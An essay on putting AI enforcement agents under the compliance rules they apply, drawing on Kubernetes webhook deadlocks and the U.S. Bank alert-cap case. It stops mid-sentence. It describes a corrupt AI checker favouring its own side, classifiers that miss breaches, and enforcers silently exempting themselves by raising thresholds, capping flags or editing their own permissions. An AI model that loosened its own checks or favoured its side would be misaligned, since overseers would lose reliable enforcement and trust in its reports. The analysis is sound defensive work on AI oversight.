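# Putting AI enforcement agents under the automated rules they enforce

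## How automated enforcement works and why the enforcer needs rules too

An automated compliance regime is a set of rules for which software does the checking, raises flags and makes the first response. In the newest regimes, AI agents do both the checking and the work being checked. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that plans its own steps and carries them out with tools such as email, databases and payment systems. A working agent does ordinary tasks such as answering customers, writing code or ordering supplies. An enforcement agent, or enforcer, checks working agents against the rules and can flag, block or clear what they do. Like working agents, enforcers read data, take decisions and make mistakes, so an organisation that runs them has to decide whether its rules bind them too. Self-application means applying a regime's rules to the enforcement agents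 that run it.

Take an invented company with 1,000 working agents and 20 enforcers. The enforcers together take 200,000 actions a month, or 10,000 each, where an action is anything from opening a log to stopping a payment. The company has five rules for its agents:

1. An agent may not spend more than its limit.
2. An agent may not open personal data without a ticket, meaning a numbered request that gives the reason for access.
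3. An agent may not approve its own request.
4. Every action goes into the log.
5. Agents may not contact one another outside recorded channels.

The company wrote these rules for working agents and has not yet decided whether "agent" includes the 20 enforcers. The rules are ordinary. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (2026), a security framework, lists approval gates for sensitive operations, separation of duties for high-impact decisions, limits on which data agents may reach, and logging. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a notice from the body that oversees US broker-dealers, lists the matching risks: agents acting without human approval, agents exceeding their authority, and decisions nobody can trace.

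### From recorded action to consequence

An automated check starts with a record. For *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026) built a monitor that sits between an agent and its tools and checks compliance with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The monitor records each step as an event (a user's message, a tool call, a consent, a request for erasure) and labels it with its purpose and the kinds of personal data it carries.

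Next the software matches the event to a rule. Under the monitor's consent rule, an event that uses personal data for some purpose passes only if an earlier event records consent to that purpose, or if the policy lists the purpose as a legitimate interest that needs no consent. The company's ticket rule has the same form, with a ticket in place of the consent. If a user tells the agent that they consented yesterday, the monitor still blocks the marketing email, because only the application's own consent ledger can create a consent event. Other systems divide rules in a similar way. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) surveys several, including AgentSpec, where each rule has a trigger that starts the check, a condition to test and an enforcement step.

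Some rules give a yes or no at this point, like a spending limit on purchases. Others need a judgement, so the check has to produce some kind of score, such as how likely it is that an attachment contains personal data or that the user authorised a deletion. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check of this kind for Claude Code, a coding agent. A model first gives a one-word verdict on each risky action, under an instruction to err towards blocking. If the verdict is to block, the model rereads the same material and reasons through it before deciding.

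The threshold is the point at which the software reacts to a score. Anthropic's design uses an instruction about caution instead of a number, but the effect is the same, and changing it reduces one kind of error while increasing another. The miss rate is the share of real breaches that a check fails to flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of rule-abiding actions that it flags. Anthropic's second look cut false alarms on ordinary traffic from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the miss rate on 52 real cases of overreach from 6.6% to 17%. If a check with those false-alarm rates ran on the company's 200,000 enforcer actions, nearly all of them harmless, someone would have to deal with about 17,000 false flags each month without the second look and about 800 with it.

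The monitor either flags or blocks an action over the threshold. A flagged action goes through but is marked for attention. Kahani and colleagues add an intermediate option, in which the monitor removes data that the task does not need and checks the action again. Their monitor also keeps two records for later review. One covers the events that passed, and the other, which compliance reviewers use, covers everything it monitored, including what it blocked and why.

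In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) ran a simulated town of AI agents that could punch, steal and set fire to buildings. Signing every action into a permanent record did not change the amount of crime when nothing used that record to enforce rules.

The last step in enforcement is the consequence. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for a reviewer agent attached to its coding agent Codex, describes a mild one. The working agent receives the reasons for the refusal and an instruction not to reach the same result by another route. After three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, the software stops the agent's turn. A person can overrule a refusal, but only for that exact action and for one retry, and the reviewer may still refuse. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure, describes heavier consequences. A registry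 could limit what an agent may do in its next dealings or revoke its authority entirely, while the person responsible for the agent remains legally accountable.

### Where agents already check agents

Codex works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and has to ask before it reaches outside, for instance to visit a blocked website or write to a folder beyond its project. People used to answer these requests, but with Auto-review a separate agent does. It reads the conversation and the proposed action, but not the working agent's private reasoning, and returns a verdict with a rationale. Anthropic made a similar check the default for its individual and team plans in August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

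The case for automating this job is that people do it badly and there is too much of it for them to do. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. In a trial with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands that researchers slipped in, while the automated check stopped 89%. IMDA, Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, accepts in its framework for agentic AI that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow is impractical at scale. At the invented company, spending one minute on each enforcer action would take about 3,300 hours a month, the working time of some 21 full-time staff, not counting any time spent checking the 1,000 working agents.

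OpenAI's internal checks go well beyond the sandbox. An AI reviewer reads every proposed change to the company's code. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) also describes a security triage agent. When an alert suggests that Codex has done something unusual, this agent reviews the logs, from the user's original request to the approvals and any network blocks, and passes its analysis to the human security team. The practice is newer in finance. According to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*, brokerage firms are exploring agents that run fraud detection and monitor trading and money-laundering alerts. The consultancy Deloitte calls systems that watch other agents "guardian agents" and has tried them in lending operations.

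### Automated compliance and duties for AI agents

Legal scholars have mostly approached the subject from the perspective of the regulated firm. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) use "automated compliance" for the hypothesis that future AI systems will be able to automate many core compliance tasks, possibly doing them faster, more reliably and more cheaply than human professionals. Their examples include probing other AI systems for flaws, monitoring for security incidents, filing transparency reports and corresponding with regulators. But an AI system cannot shorten a six-month waiting period set by law or stand guard at a data centre, and some tests inherently need human input.

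They therefore propose that certain AI laws take effect only once a tool exists that can automate compliance with them. Their model clause, with figures they offer as placeholders, requires a false-alarm rate and a miss rate of at most 1% each, a price of at most $10,000 per evaluation, and a summary that a person can review. In effect, the clause sets an entry test for a checker but does not cover what the checker may do once it is running.

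O'Keefe and Frazier write only briefly about automating the regulator's side. They suggest that regulators' AI systems could analyse comments on draft rules and answer a firm's request for guidance almost at once. They add that many governance tasks should stay exclusively human, and that regulators' and firms' systems should interact under predetermined rules that limit abuse by either side, but they don't say what those rules should be. In a shorter version of their argument, Lawfare's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, they concede that scholarship has barely begun on the question.

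*Law-Following AI* (2025), an earlier article by O'Keefe and other colleagues, proposes that the law place duties directly on AI agents. It introduces the term "legal actor" for an entity whose actions the law treats as its own and which owes duties, even if it has no rights. Young children have rights but few duties, so having duties without rights is at least coherent. One objection is that many legal duties depend on intention, and it is doubtful whether software intends anything. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts already infer human intentions from outward evidence and could do the same from an agent's instructions and written reasoning. Failing that, a breach could depend only on whether the agent did the forbidden thing. They also argue that developers could not use their agents to escape responsibility, because developers and users would still have to make sure the agents follow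 the law.

Enforcers are close to the hardest case for this proposal. According to the article, people without assistance will not be able to judge the conduct of advanced AI systems reliably, so governments may need AI overseers. It describes hypothetical official agents with the power to open tax records, start legal proceedings or decide on benefits. In one example, an AI prison warden fabricates a doctor's note and deprives a prisoner of medicine. The prisoner could sue a human warden, but US law does not treat the software as a person who can be sued, and where the state is immune the prisoner may have no remedy.

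An agent may break a rule even when it has been told to follow it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), a study of agents that buy goods under environmental rules, found that compliance depended on the whole institutional setting, including managers' preferences, signals from peers and urgent deadlines. An enforcement agent with a backlog to clear faces similar pressure, which is a reason to check its conduct as well as instruct it.

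### The case for binding the enforcer

The simplest argument for putting the enforcer under rules is that it is the same kind of system as the agent it checks. OpenAI describes the Auto-review reviewer as "itself a Codex agent with a narrower job". A company checks its working agents because they misread instructions, overstep their authority, or fall for malicious text planted in a web page. The reviewer is prone to the same failures, though its narrower job gives it fewer opportunities to make them.

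Enforcers also tend to have access to a lot of data. OpenAI's triage agent can read users' requests, tool results and approval decisions. In the invented company, an enforcer that looks for leaks of personal data has a reason to open every file that might contain some. IMDA calls agents' access to sensitive data, together with their ability to change records or make payments, a double-edged sword, and this applies to enforcers at least as much as to working agents. But how much access an enforcer has is partly a design choice. Anthropic's classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and the Codex reviewer can gather further context only through read-only checks.

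Enforcers can also make mistakes. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had consented to it. An enforcer that clears a breach in this way leaves an approval on file, which may make the breach harder to find than if nobody had checked.

The most direct evidence on misuse comes from the simulated town. Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided its agents among three organisations and let a central host, run by one of the three, judge every action. An honest host stopped all crime. When the host's organisation cheated, the host let through 71 crimes by its own side, upheld none of 42 complaints against its own agents, and upheld all 55 of its side's false reports against innocent agents. The other agents kept filing reports that had no effect, but none proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation, although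 the town's rules allowed it. When each organisation instead verified a shared record for itself, the same cheating produced no crimes or false convictions in ten runs.

Two of the three researchers designed the record-keeping protocol that performed best, but the team registered the studies in advance and published its code and data. All the agents ran on Grok models. The host was a service that the researchers set to cheat, so the experiment is evidence of how much harm a corrupt checker can do, but not of how often an AI enforcer would become corrupt. The evidence of harm is probably enough for the company, because it cannot count on its 1,000 working agents to notice, or to act, if an enforcer starts to favour someone.

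### Why the same rules cannot simply apply to everyone

The company could simply define "agent" to mean all 1,020 agents, enforcers included. The spending limit would cause little trouble, but an enforcer that searches outgoing mail for customers' details could not follow the ticket rule, because it has to open the messages to find out which ones to name in the ticket. If enforcers must check every log entry and each check is also logged, the checking never ends. Two enforcers could also follow the rule on recorded contact and still warn a suspect, if they discuss it on a channel it can read.

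Worse, the regime could lock up. If any repair to an enforcer needs clearance from an enforcer, and a fault takes down all 20 at once, none is left to clear the repair. This is a circular dependency, in which a checker cannot start or be repaired until it has approved itself.

The usual solution is an exemption, a written decision that a rule does not apply to a named agent or action. The GDPR monitor of Kahani and colleagues allows exemptions. It counts customer support as a legitimate interest that needs no consent event, and the policy can exempt audits or fraud prevention from the erasure rule. Anthropic likewise pairs more than twenty block rules with a narrow list of exceptions. An enforcer can similarly be subject to the rules and still hold a few exemptions, provided that someone else writes them and someone checks that the enforcer stays within them.

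### Conflict of interest, self-exemption and knowledge of the checks

It is hard to find a reviewer without a conflict of interest, which is a stake in, or tie to, what it reviews that could bias its judgement. If one of the company's enforcers reviews another, the two may run on the same model and report to the same manager, and their roles may be reversed next week. A human reviewer has fewer of these ties but can check only a small part of 200,000 actions. Working agents are a poor substitute because an enforcer they criticise may later rule on their own requests.

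An enforcer may control the settings that determine what gets checked, and by changing them it can exempt itself from a rule without asking. A silent exemption is a threshold, cap, filter or gap in coverage that frees someone from a rule without any written decision. People often create these exemptions. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of users in its internal traffic allow every command that begins with "python". Anthropic found that 5% of active command-line users of Claude Code in June 2026 let the agent run any shell command, and another 43% had rules so broad that they came to nearly the same thing. Anthropic's automated check sets such rules aside while it is on, and its default block rules cover agents that edit their own permissions or disable logging. Gaps can also be part of the design. Auto-review checks only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, so it doesn't review anything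 the sandbox already permits. An enforcer can also exempt itself without bad intent. If it raises a threshold to get rid of false alarms, and the same threshold governs enforcers, it has loosened the rule for itself too.

The remaining difficulty is how much the enforcer knows. The rules themselves can be public, as OpenAI's default policy for its reviewer is. But an enforcer may also be able to look up details that a working agent would have to guess: the exact thresholds, the share of actions that get a second look, and the location of planted violations, which are known breaches that overseers insert to see whether the enforcer reports them. Developers already take similar precautions on a smaller scale. When Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI systems for safety, probed Anthropic's classifier, it kept a second set of attacks hidden so that Anthropic could not tune the classifier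 to the test. Hiding a test from the company's enforcers is harder, because their job includes reading the logs where the test would show up.

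## Deciding which rules can apply to the enforcer

Whether "agent" should include the company's 20 enforcers depends on the rule. Some rules can apply to an enforcer as written, some can apply in a changed form, and others would stop enforcement if they applied at all. The company should assume by default that a rule applies as written, and anyone who wants a change or an exemption should have to give a reason.

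### A procedure for sorting the rules

1. List what the enforcer does. Include start-up, updates, repairs and shutdown as well as its daily checks, because the worst conflicts tend to appear there.
2. Take one rule and one of those actions, and ask whether the enforcer could obey the rule as written and still carry out the action. For start-up and repair, suppose that every enforcer is off and ask whether the rule lets anyone switch them on again. If the answer is yes, the rule applies unchanged.
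3. If the answer is no, write down the harm that the rule prevents and look for another way to prevent it. If there is one, the rule applies in that changed form.
4. If there is none, the rule cannot apply to that action without stopping enforcement. Write an exemption for that action alone, and name the person or control that covers it instead.

Because the procedure is applied to each action separately, a rule can apply unchanged to most of what an enforcer does but not to its restart. This keeps exemptions small. A company that exempts its enforcers from the logging rule entirely because of one awkward case loses the record of everything else they do.

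The spending limit applies to the enforcer unchanged, because reading, comparing and flagging don't involve buying anything. But the company should exclude the cost of running the enforcer's own model from the limit. Otherwise, the enforcer could reach the limit in a busy month and stop checking.

An enforcer that searches mail cannot name the messages in advance, so the ticket rule has to change for it. The rule exists to stop agents from browsing personal data without a reason. A standing ticket can mostly prevent this if it names the mailboxes, the purpose and an expiry date, and if the log lists every message opened. If the enforcer then needs to read one customer's full file, it can name that file in advance, so the ordinary rule applies again.

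The rule against self-approval applies unchanged to nearly everything an enforcer requests. An enforcer that requests wider access or a new threshold can wait for someone else's approval. The rule matters more for enforcers than for working agents because enforcers have the power to clear requests. It doesn't work for a restart after all 20 enforcers have failed, because no other enforcer is available to approve it. The company has to take restarts and repairs out of the automated approval route and assign them to a named person.

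The logging rule applies to the enforcer, with a change to stop log entries from generating more entries. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices*, a guide to automated checks in the server software Kubernetes, describes the same loop, in which a checker that records each change it makes can end up responding to its own records. The guide recommends labeling those records and having the checker skip anything with that label. The company can likewise log each enforcer action once, without logging the act of logging, and have someone other than the enforcer review the entries in batches.

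The rule on recorded contact becomes stricter for enforcers. They can keep to recorded channels, but the agents they are discussing must not be able to read those channels.

### How a checker can block its own restart

The restart problem is an example of circular dependency, and the best-documented cases come from Kubernetes, which runs programs across a group of servers called a cluster. Every request to create, change or delete something in the cluster goes to a central program, the API server. Before accepting a request, the API server can call an admission webhook, a separate program that approves or refuses the change and in some cases alters it. A webhook often runs on the same cluster it checks, so Kubernetes has to start it like any other program, which may require the webhook's own approval.

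In one example from the Kubernetes guide, a webhook lets a program start only if it carries the label "env: prod", but the webhook's own server program lacks that label. This causes no problem until the machine running the server program fails and Kubernetes tries to start the program on a healthy machine. The existing webhook server then correctly applies its rule and rejects the unlabeled program, so Kubernetes cannot move it.

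*Webhook bootstrap problem*, from the handbook for Kubebuilder, a toolkit for writing such programs, describes a version in which the webhook has never run. An operator registers a webhook that must approve every new program, then tells Kubernetes to start the webhook's own program. Kubernetes holds the request until the webhook approves it, but the webhook is inside the program waiting to start, so the installation hangs.

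Two webhooks can check each other, so that neither checks itself, as long as one of them is running. If both go down at the same time, each needs the other's approval to start, so neither can. The company would have the same problem if it paired its enforcers and let each approve the other's repairs, because a bad update to a shared model could take down both.

The circular dependency can also run through something the checker depends on. An engineer who blogs as zwindler (2026) describes such a case in *Kyverno killed my API Server. Again*. Kyverno is a widely used policy checker that works as a webhook. In February 2026, the engineer's team upgraded a test cluster from Kubernetes 1.32 to 1.34. On its first start, the new version creates a record of the network addresses the cluster may use. The API server needed Kyverno's approval for that record, but it could reach Kyverno only over the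 network that the record was supposed to set up. The team had configured the API server to reject any request that Kyverno did not answer, so it rejected its own record and kept crashing.

The team's usual fix was to delete Kyverno's registration, but that required the API server, which would not start. A colleague used emergency access to the machine's configuration to switch off all approving webhooks at start-up. The team could switch the webhooks back on once the network and Kyverno were running. It then exempted two types of network record from Kyverno's checks. The software vendor Broadcom warns in a support notice about upgrades to version 1.34.1 that another policy checker, Gatekeeper, can make an upgrade fail or get stuck on clusters with a single control server.

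An update introduced the dependency in zwindler's case after the team had written its rules, so the company has to sort the rules again whenever it updates the enforcers or the systems they run on. The case also shows why a repair route has to work when everything above it is down.

According to Kubebuilder, a webhook has no bootstrap problem if it checks a different type of object from the ones needed to run it. By the same reasoning, an enforcer that checks only payments cannot block its own restart. The company needs the restart exemption only for an enforcer that can, such as one that approves software changes.

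### Excluding the checker from its own checks

The official advice is to exclude the webhook's own namespace from its checks. A namespace is a named compartment of the cluster, and a webhook's settings can limit which namespaces it covers. With this exclusion, the webhook's restart goes through without a check.

Excluding a webhook's namespace from its own rules also exempts everything else in that namespace. Anyone who can create programs there can run one that the webhook would refuse elsewhere, so Kubernetes advises operators to limit who may create or modify anything in it. The *Kyverno End User Threat Model and Hardening Guide* (2026), by the security firm ControlPlane, lists Kyverno's default exclusion of its own namespace as one of 13 threats. But removing the exclusion is dangerous too. According to Kyverno's *Troubleshooting*, when a Kyverno outage blocks a whole cluster, it is usually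 because the operators had not excluded Kyverno's namespace, or possibly those of critical system components.

Operators can also exclude only programs with a certain label, an option Kubebuilder offers for namespaces that the webhook shares with other programs. This exclusion is narrower, but Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* warns that users may be able to skip a webhook by setting labels on their own objects. An exemption's safety therefore depends on who controls what triggers it, as well as on how much it covers. At the company, the restart exemption should depend on an identity that the platform assigns to each enforcer rather than on a tag in the request, because any agent could write that tag.

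Kubernetes also has a built-in exemption. The API server never calls webhooks about changes to webhook configurations, the records that determine which webhooks exist and what they check. If a webhook could block changes to its own configuration, one faulty rule could lock everyone out, because the fix would have to pass the faulty webhook's check. The exemption also means that a user with enough privileges can delete the configuration, and no webhook can stop it. At start-up, the API server may accept requests before anyone has created the policies or the server has loaded them, which leaves a second gap.

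### Policies loaded from files

Kubernetes 1.36, released on 22 April, introduced a way to close both gaps (Kubernetes, 2026). An operator can put policies in files on the API server's disk, and the server loads them before it starts serving requests (Kubernetes, *Manifest-Based Admission Control*). Nobody can change or delete these policies through the API. Unlike webhooks registered in the ordinary way, they can also check changes to the other policies. In one example, a policy in a file refuses any attempt to modify or delete another policy labelled "protected".

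This does not bring back the risk of a lock-out, because the operator fixes a faulty policy by editing its file, and the API server picks up the change. The policy cannot block the edit, since the edit never passes through the API. An invalid file at start-up prevents the server from starting, which the Kubernetes developers consider safer than running without the expected policies. If a file becomes invalid while the server is running, the server keeps the last valid version and logs the error.

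Policies in files are less flexible than ordinary policies, which can read their settings from a list that someone keeps up to date in the cluster. Policies in files have to work before the cluster's database is available, so they cannot refer to anything stored in it. If the company built its ticket rule this way, the rule could check that a request contained a ticket number but could not look up whether the ticket existed. Webhooks defined in files need a fixed web address, because the cluster's internal network may not be running yet.

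Kubernetes' *KEP-5793*, the feature's design document, lists further drawbacks. Users cannot list these policies through the API, and when a request fails they cannot easily tell which kind of policy blocked it. A cluster with several API servers needs the same files on each one, and Kubernetes does not synchronize them. *KEP-5793* also considers relying on outside tools to restore ordinary policies after someone deletes them, but rejects this because users could still delete the policies and the gap at start-up would remain.

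Storing the rules in files on disk also shifts the power to remove them to whoever can write to that disk. This helps if different people run the cluster day to day and maintain the machines underneath, but does little if the same people do both. The company would gain nothing from such a file if its enforcers could edit it.

There is a good argument for the feature's design, but not yet much of a record of how it performs. The idea goes back to a 2020 proposal, but the feature was still in alpha, and off by default, in version 1.36. Kubernetes (2026) moved it to beta in version 1.37 on 26 August. According to the design document, it is on by default from beta onwards but has no effect until an operator supplies files. Version 1.37 is still the current release in early December 2026, and 1.38 is due on 16 December. Before the feature can become stable, the design document requires feedback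 from at least two production users and stable use in production over at least two releases.

Version 1.37 also added a broader exemption. By default, the API server no longer calls webhooks for requests that establish who a user is or what that user may do. A webhook that blocked these requests could shut everyone out of the cluster, including anyone trying to repair it. Operators can restore the old behaviour, but the designers plan to remove that option after three releases or 12 months.

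### Failing open and failing closed

An operator also has to decide what happens to ordinary requests while a checker is down. The system can fail open, letting requests through unchecked, or fail closed, refusing them. Kubernetes lets operators choose for each webhook and fails closed by default. The choice takes effect when the webhook returns an error or times out. The default timeout is ten seconds, and operators can set it anywhere from one to 30.

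The main argument for failing closed is that attackers can cause outages. SUSE's *Threat model* describes an attacker who floods a webhook with traffic until it stops responding. If the system failed open, the flood would also let forbidden requests through. Failing open is the first threat ControlPlane lists for Kyverno. *Kyverno End User Threat Model and Hardening Guide, by ControlPlane* (Zhao, 2026), the Kyverno project's summary of that work, counts failing open among the misconfigurations behind the most significant risks.

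However, a checker that fails closed can do more damage than the breaches it prevents. ControlPlane warns that if Kyverno fails while set to fail closed, nobody may be able to create anything in the cluster, and production could stop. According to zwindler, the February deadlock also depended on this setting.

For webhooks that alter requests, Kubernetes recommends letting the webhook fail open and checking the final result separately. Suppose a webhook adds a required security setting to requests that lack it. If the webhook is down, requests that already contain the setting go through, and the final check refuses the rest. That check can be a simple rule inside the API server, so it doesn't depend on a separate program that could fail. Kubernetes recommends such built-in rules over webhooks wherever possible.

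Another option is to fail closed but let certain people skip the webhook in an emergency, using a permission the Kubernetes documentation calls "breakglass". Someone then has to decide in advance who gets that permission. Failing open silently exempts anyone who sends a request during the outage.

Applying the rules to the enforcers makes it harder to choose between failing open and failing closed, because it adds a second level of checks. Suppose the company adds a monitor that checks the 20 enforcers, while the enforcers go on checking the 1,000 working agents. If both levels fail closed, an outage of the monitor stops the enforcers, which stops all the working agents. If the monitor's checks fail open, the enforcers keep supervising the working agents. At 200,000 enforcer actions a month, a three-hour outage would let about 830 of them through unchecked, few enough for people to review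 afterwards.

The company could therefore let the monitor fail open for reading and flagging, and review those actions later. The monitor should fail closed when an enforcer tries to change a threshold, widen its own permissions, alter the log or release a payment. A later review may not happen in time to recover the money, and it would be of little use if the enforcer could have changed the log.

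### What carries over to AI enforcers

Most of these precautions deal with which parts of a system must be running before others can start, so they apply no matter how the checker makes its decisions. Like a webhook, an AI enforcer that is down cannot approve its own repair. The company needs a person who can restart the enforcers without their approval, using a method that works when all 20 are off. It can also follow the example of the policies in files by writing a short set of fixed rules that no enforcer can edit and that stop enforcers from changing their own thresholds or deleting other rules. Fixed rules suit conditions that software can test exactly, such as who sent a request and what it would change, but they cannot determine whether an enforcer opened more personal data than it needed.

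An AI enforcer is harder to predict than the webhook. An engineer can read the "env: prod" rule and work out that the webhook will refuse its own restart. But an AI enforcer's decision may depend on how someone worded the request or on what else the enforcer has just read, so it might approve a restart nine times and refuse it the tenth. Engineers can't reliably find that kind of deadlock by reading the rules. The company would have to rehearse the restart many times, and could still miss a rare refusal.

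Suppose each of the 20 enforcers needs one clearance from an AI before it can restart. If the AI wrongly refuses 0.4% of harmless requests, the false-alarm rate Anthropic measured for its automated check, at least one enforcer will fail to restart in about 8% of full restarts. At 8.5%, the rate Anthropic measured before it added its second look, the figure is about 83%. The calculation borrows rates from coding work and assumes the errors are independent. In practice, 20 nearly identical requests to the same model might all pass or all fail, and if they all fail, the company has no enforcers. This is a strong reason to keep AI judgement out of start-up and repair entirely.

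Failing closed also protects less when the checker is an AI. Errors and timeouts trigger it, but an AI enforcer can misjudge a request and still return a valid approval on time, so the system registers no failure. Most of the misses Anthropic examined were of this kind. The company could let its enforcers answer "cannot tell" and treat that answer as a refusal, but this only helps if the enforcer notices that it is unsure.

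Kubernetes webhooks are meant to respond within milliseconds, but a model that reads a long log and reasons about it may need much longer. With a short time limit, timeouts would trigger the failure setting during normal operation as well as during outages. If the system failed open, the cases that took longest to judge, many of them probably difficult, would go through unchecked.

An exemption covers more when the exempt program can choose its own actions. A webhook does only what it is coded to do, so the main danger in an excluded namespace is that someone else will put a forbidden program there. An AI enforcer could itself use the excluded area in ways nobody planned. Its exemption should therefore name the permitted action, such as restarting from an approved version, and keep everything else it does there subject to the rules.

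## Limiting the exemptions that enforcers give themselves

A narrow written exemption does little good if the enforcer can get the same freedom by changing a setting. Suppose one of the company's enforcers flags 300 outgoing messages a day for possible leaks of personal data, but staff can review only 100. Someone, perhaps the enforcer itself, then caps flags at 100 a day. The rule on personal data still stands and nobody has approved an exemption, but 200 suspicious messages a day now leave the company unreviewed.

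This silent exemption is much harder to find than a written one. An auditor can ask to see every written exemption and who signed it, but the cap is one line in a settings file full of harmless lines, and whoever added it may have seen it as a way to manage the workload. The messages it releases carry no flag, so they don't appear in any list of problems. The daily report even looks better, because reviewers now clear every flag they receive. An auditor who rechecks those flags will find that the staff handled each one properly.

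A cap also works worse than a high threshold when breaches become more common. A threshold releases everything below a fixed score, but under a cap, the score an event needs to be flagged depends on how many others score higher, so the check becomes more lenient as breaches increase. If 150 messages a day deserve a flag, a cap of 100 releases 50 of them. If an attack raises the number to 1,000, the same cap releases 900.

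### The alert caps at U.S. Bank

American banks have to watch their customers' transactions for signs of money laundering and report suspicious ones to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit. A bank is in much the same position as an enforcement agent, because it checks others and is bound by rules about how well it does so. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes how U.S. Bank used settings in its monitoring software to avoid much of the required monitoring and reporting for years.

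The bank had used a commercial program called Searchspace since 2004. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018), one part scored activity each month and raised alerts on the accounts or customers with the highest totals. Another ran 22 rules, called queries, that looked for particular signs of suspicious activity. An investigator then reviewed each alert and decided whether the bank should file a report.

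The scoring tool produced a fixed number of alerts each month from the start, on the vendor's recommendation. The bank cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although the bank was growing. It also capped the six queries that produced the most alerts.

A third setting, the 90-day rule, stopped the queries from raising a new alert on any account that had produced one in the past 90 days. It applied however suspicious the new activity was, and even if the earlier alert had led to a report, so an account the bank had just reported could go three months without a new query alert. A rule like this can spare investigators from seeing the same case twice, but a 2013 review of only three queries found that it had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts. The Department of Justice puts the figure at up to 6,000, and uses "productive or potentially productive" for cases where a consultant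 could find no reasonable explanation for the activity.

Searchspace also did not monitor the Western Union transfers that non-customers made at the bank's branches from 2009 to 2014. The branches handled 1.1 million Western Union transactions in 2012, worth $582 million, and about half came from non-customers. Employees filled out forms about transfers that worried them, but the anti-money-laundering department did not investigate the forms until June 2013.

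The bank kept the caps because they saved money on staff. It had about 30 investigators in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. One employee wrote that the number of query alerts staff worked was increasingly based "solely on staffing levels" and called this a risk. In a review of wire transfers in June 2013, the software had raised alerts on more than 57,000 customers, some of them possibly duplicates, and the bank had examined fewer than 100.

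The bank also had good evidence of what it was missing. From 2007 it ran below-threshold tests, in which investigators reviewed a sample of the alerts that fell just under the thresholds. In November 2011, staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed in these tests over the past year had led to a report. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the tests in April 2012. FinCEN concluded that the bank stopped them because they showed a problem it was failing to address.

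The sample came from just below the line, where suspicious cases are likely to be most common, so the share of suspicious cases among all unflagged transactions was probably lower than 50%. But an outside consultant later found a similar problem. Of 68 accounts that queries had picked out in 2013 but the limits had excluded, 26 had activity with no reasonable explanation. The same was true of 21 of the 97 accounts from the scoring tool.

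Independent validation, a test of the system by someone who neither built nor runs it, might have exposed the caps earlier. The OCC, the bank's main federal regulator, found in 2008 that the bank had not validated Searchspace properly. In 2010 it found that the bank had validated the system, but that the person responsible for the validation also had primary duties for the system. The manager of Searchspace then wrote the validations himself and asked a colleague to read and sign them. He told the colleague that an outside review would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and that "until we are forced to go there . . . you are sufficient."

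Managers also kept the caps from people who might have objected. Compliance staff did not volunteer problems to the OCC. When new officials took over the programme in 2012, their predecessors told them that the regulators knew about the practice and had at least tacitly approved it. In 2013, the chief compliance officer removed references to the caps from a presentation that employees had prepared for the chief executive. The bank began to fix the problem only in June 2014, after questions from the OCC led its chief risk officer to hire outside lawyers.

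The bank then had to review old transactions in what are called look-backs. These produced more than 24,000 new alerts and 2,121 late reports, covering over $700 million in suspicious activity. Of these reports, 1,528 were late because of the alert limits, 431 because of the Western Union gap, and the rest because of poor handling of high-risk customers. Each look-back covered only six months, so the full number of missed reports was probably much higher.

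FinCEN set its penalty at $185 million in February 2018, the OCC fined the bank $75 million, and the bank's parent company agreed to forfeit $528 million to settle criminal charges. These amounts overlap because payments to one authority counted towards what the bank owed another. Bethencourt's *FinCEN Fines Former Compliance Executive for AML Failures* puts the total at more than $613 million. In 2020, FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. Two subordinates had told him that the caps made the system inadequate.

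### When an enforcer controls its own settings

U.S. Bank could limit its own enforcement without changing any law or asking for an exemption, because the department that had to investigate the alerts also capped how many there would be. The same department tested the caps, and its managers could end the testing when the results were bad. The bank kept the caps secret from the regulator, but staff knew about them, and several had objected in writing. Better detection alone would not have helped much, because the test results had to reach someone who had the power to change the caps and no need to save money on investigators.

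A cap does have some justification, though. The consultant estimated that the bank would have filed 561 more reports between April 2006 and December 2008 if it had kept the scoring tool's limit at 1,000 alerts a month instead of reducing it to 500. If that meant 500 extra alerts in each of the 33 months, only about one in 30 would have led to a report. A department with a fixed budget can review only a limited number of alerts, but it should not set that limit alone and leave no record of the decision.

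People made all the decisions at U.S. Bank, and the software followed their settings, so the case cannot show how often an AI enforcer would loosen its own settings. But the company could easily give an enforcer the same opportunity by telling it to keep its queue short and letting it adjust its threshold. The enforcer could then meet its target by flagging less.

AI weakens the bank's excuse for capping what its software examines, because an AI enforcer can read far more alerts than 30 investigators could. The limits become how many serious cases people can decide and how much the models cost to run. Both still give someone a reason to want fewer flags.

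Someone other than the enforcer should therefore approve any looser threshold, new filter or longer period like the 90-day rule, as with an enforcer's other requests. An enforcer could make a check stricter without approval, as long as the extra flags don't overwhelm the reviewers and create pressure for a cap. The same limits should apply to the human team that runs the enforcers, since it has the same backlog.

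### Estimating how much the enforcer missed

A below-threshold test can reveal a silent exemption even when nobody knows which setting causes it. Suppose the mail enforcer leaves 4,000 messages unflagged in a week. Someone outside the enforcement team reads a random sample of 200 and finds 20 breaches. That is 10% of the sample, so the enforcer probably missed about 400 breaches that week.

The estimate is uncertain because another 200 messages would have contained a slightly different number of breaches. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error:

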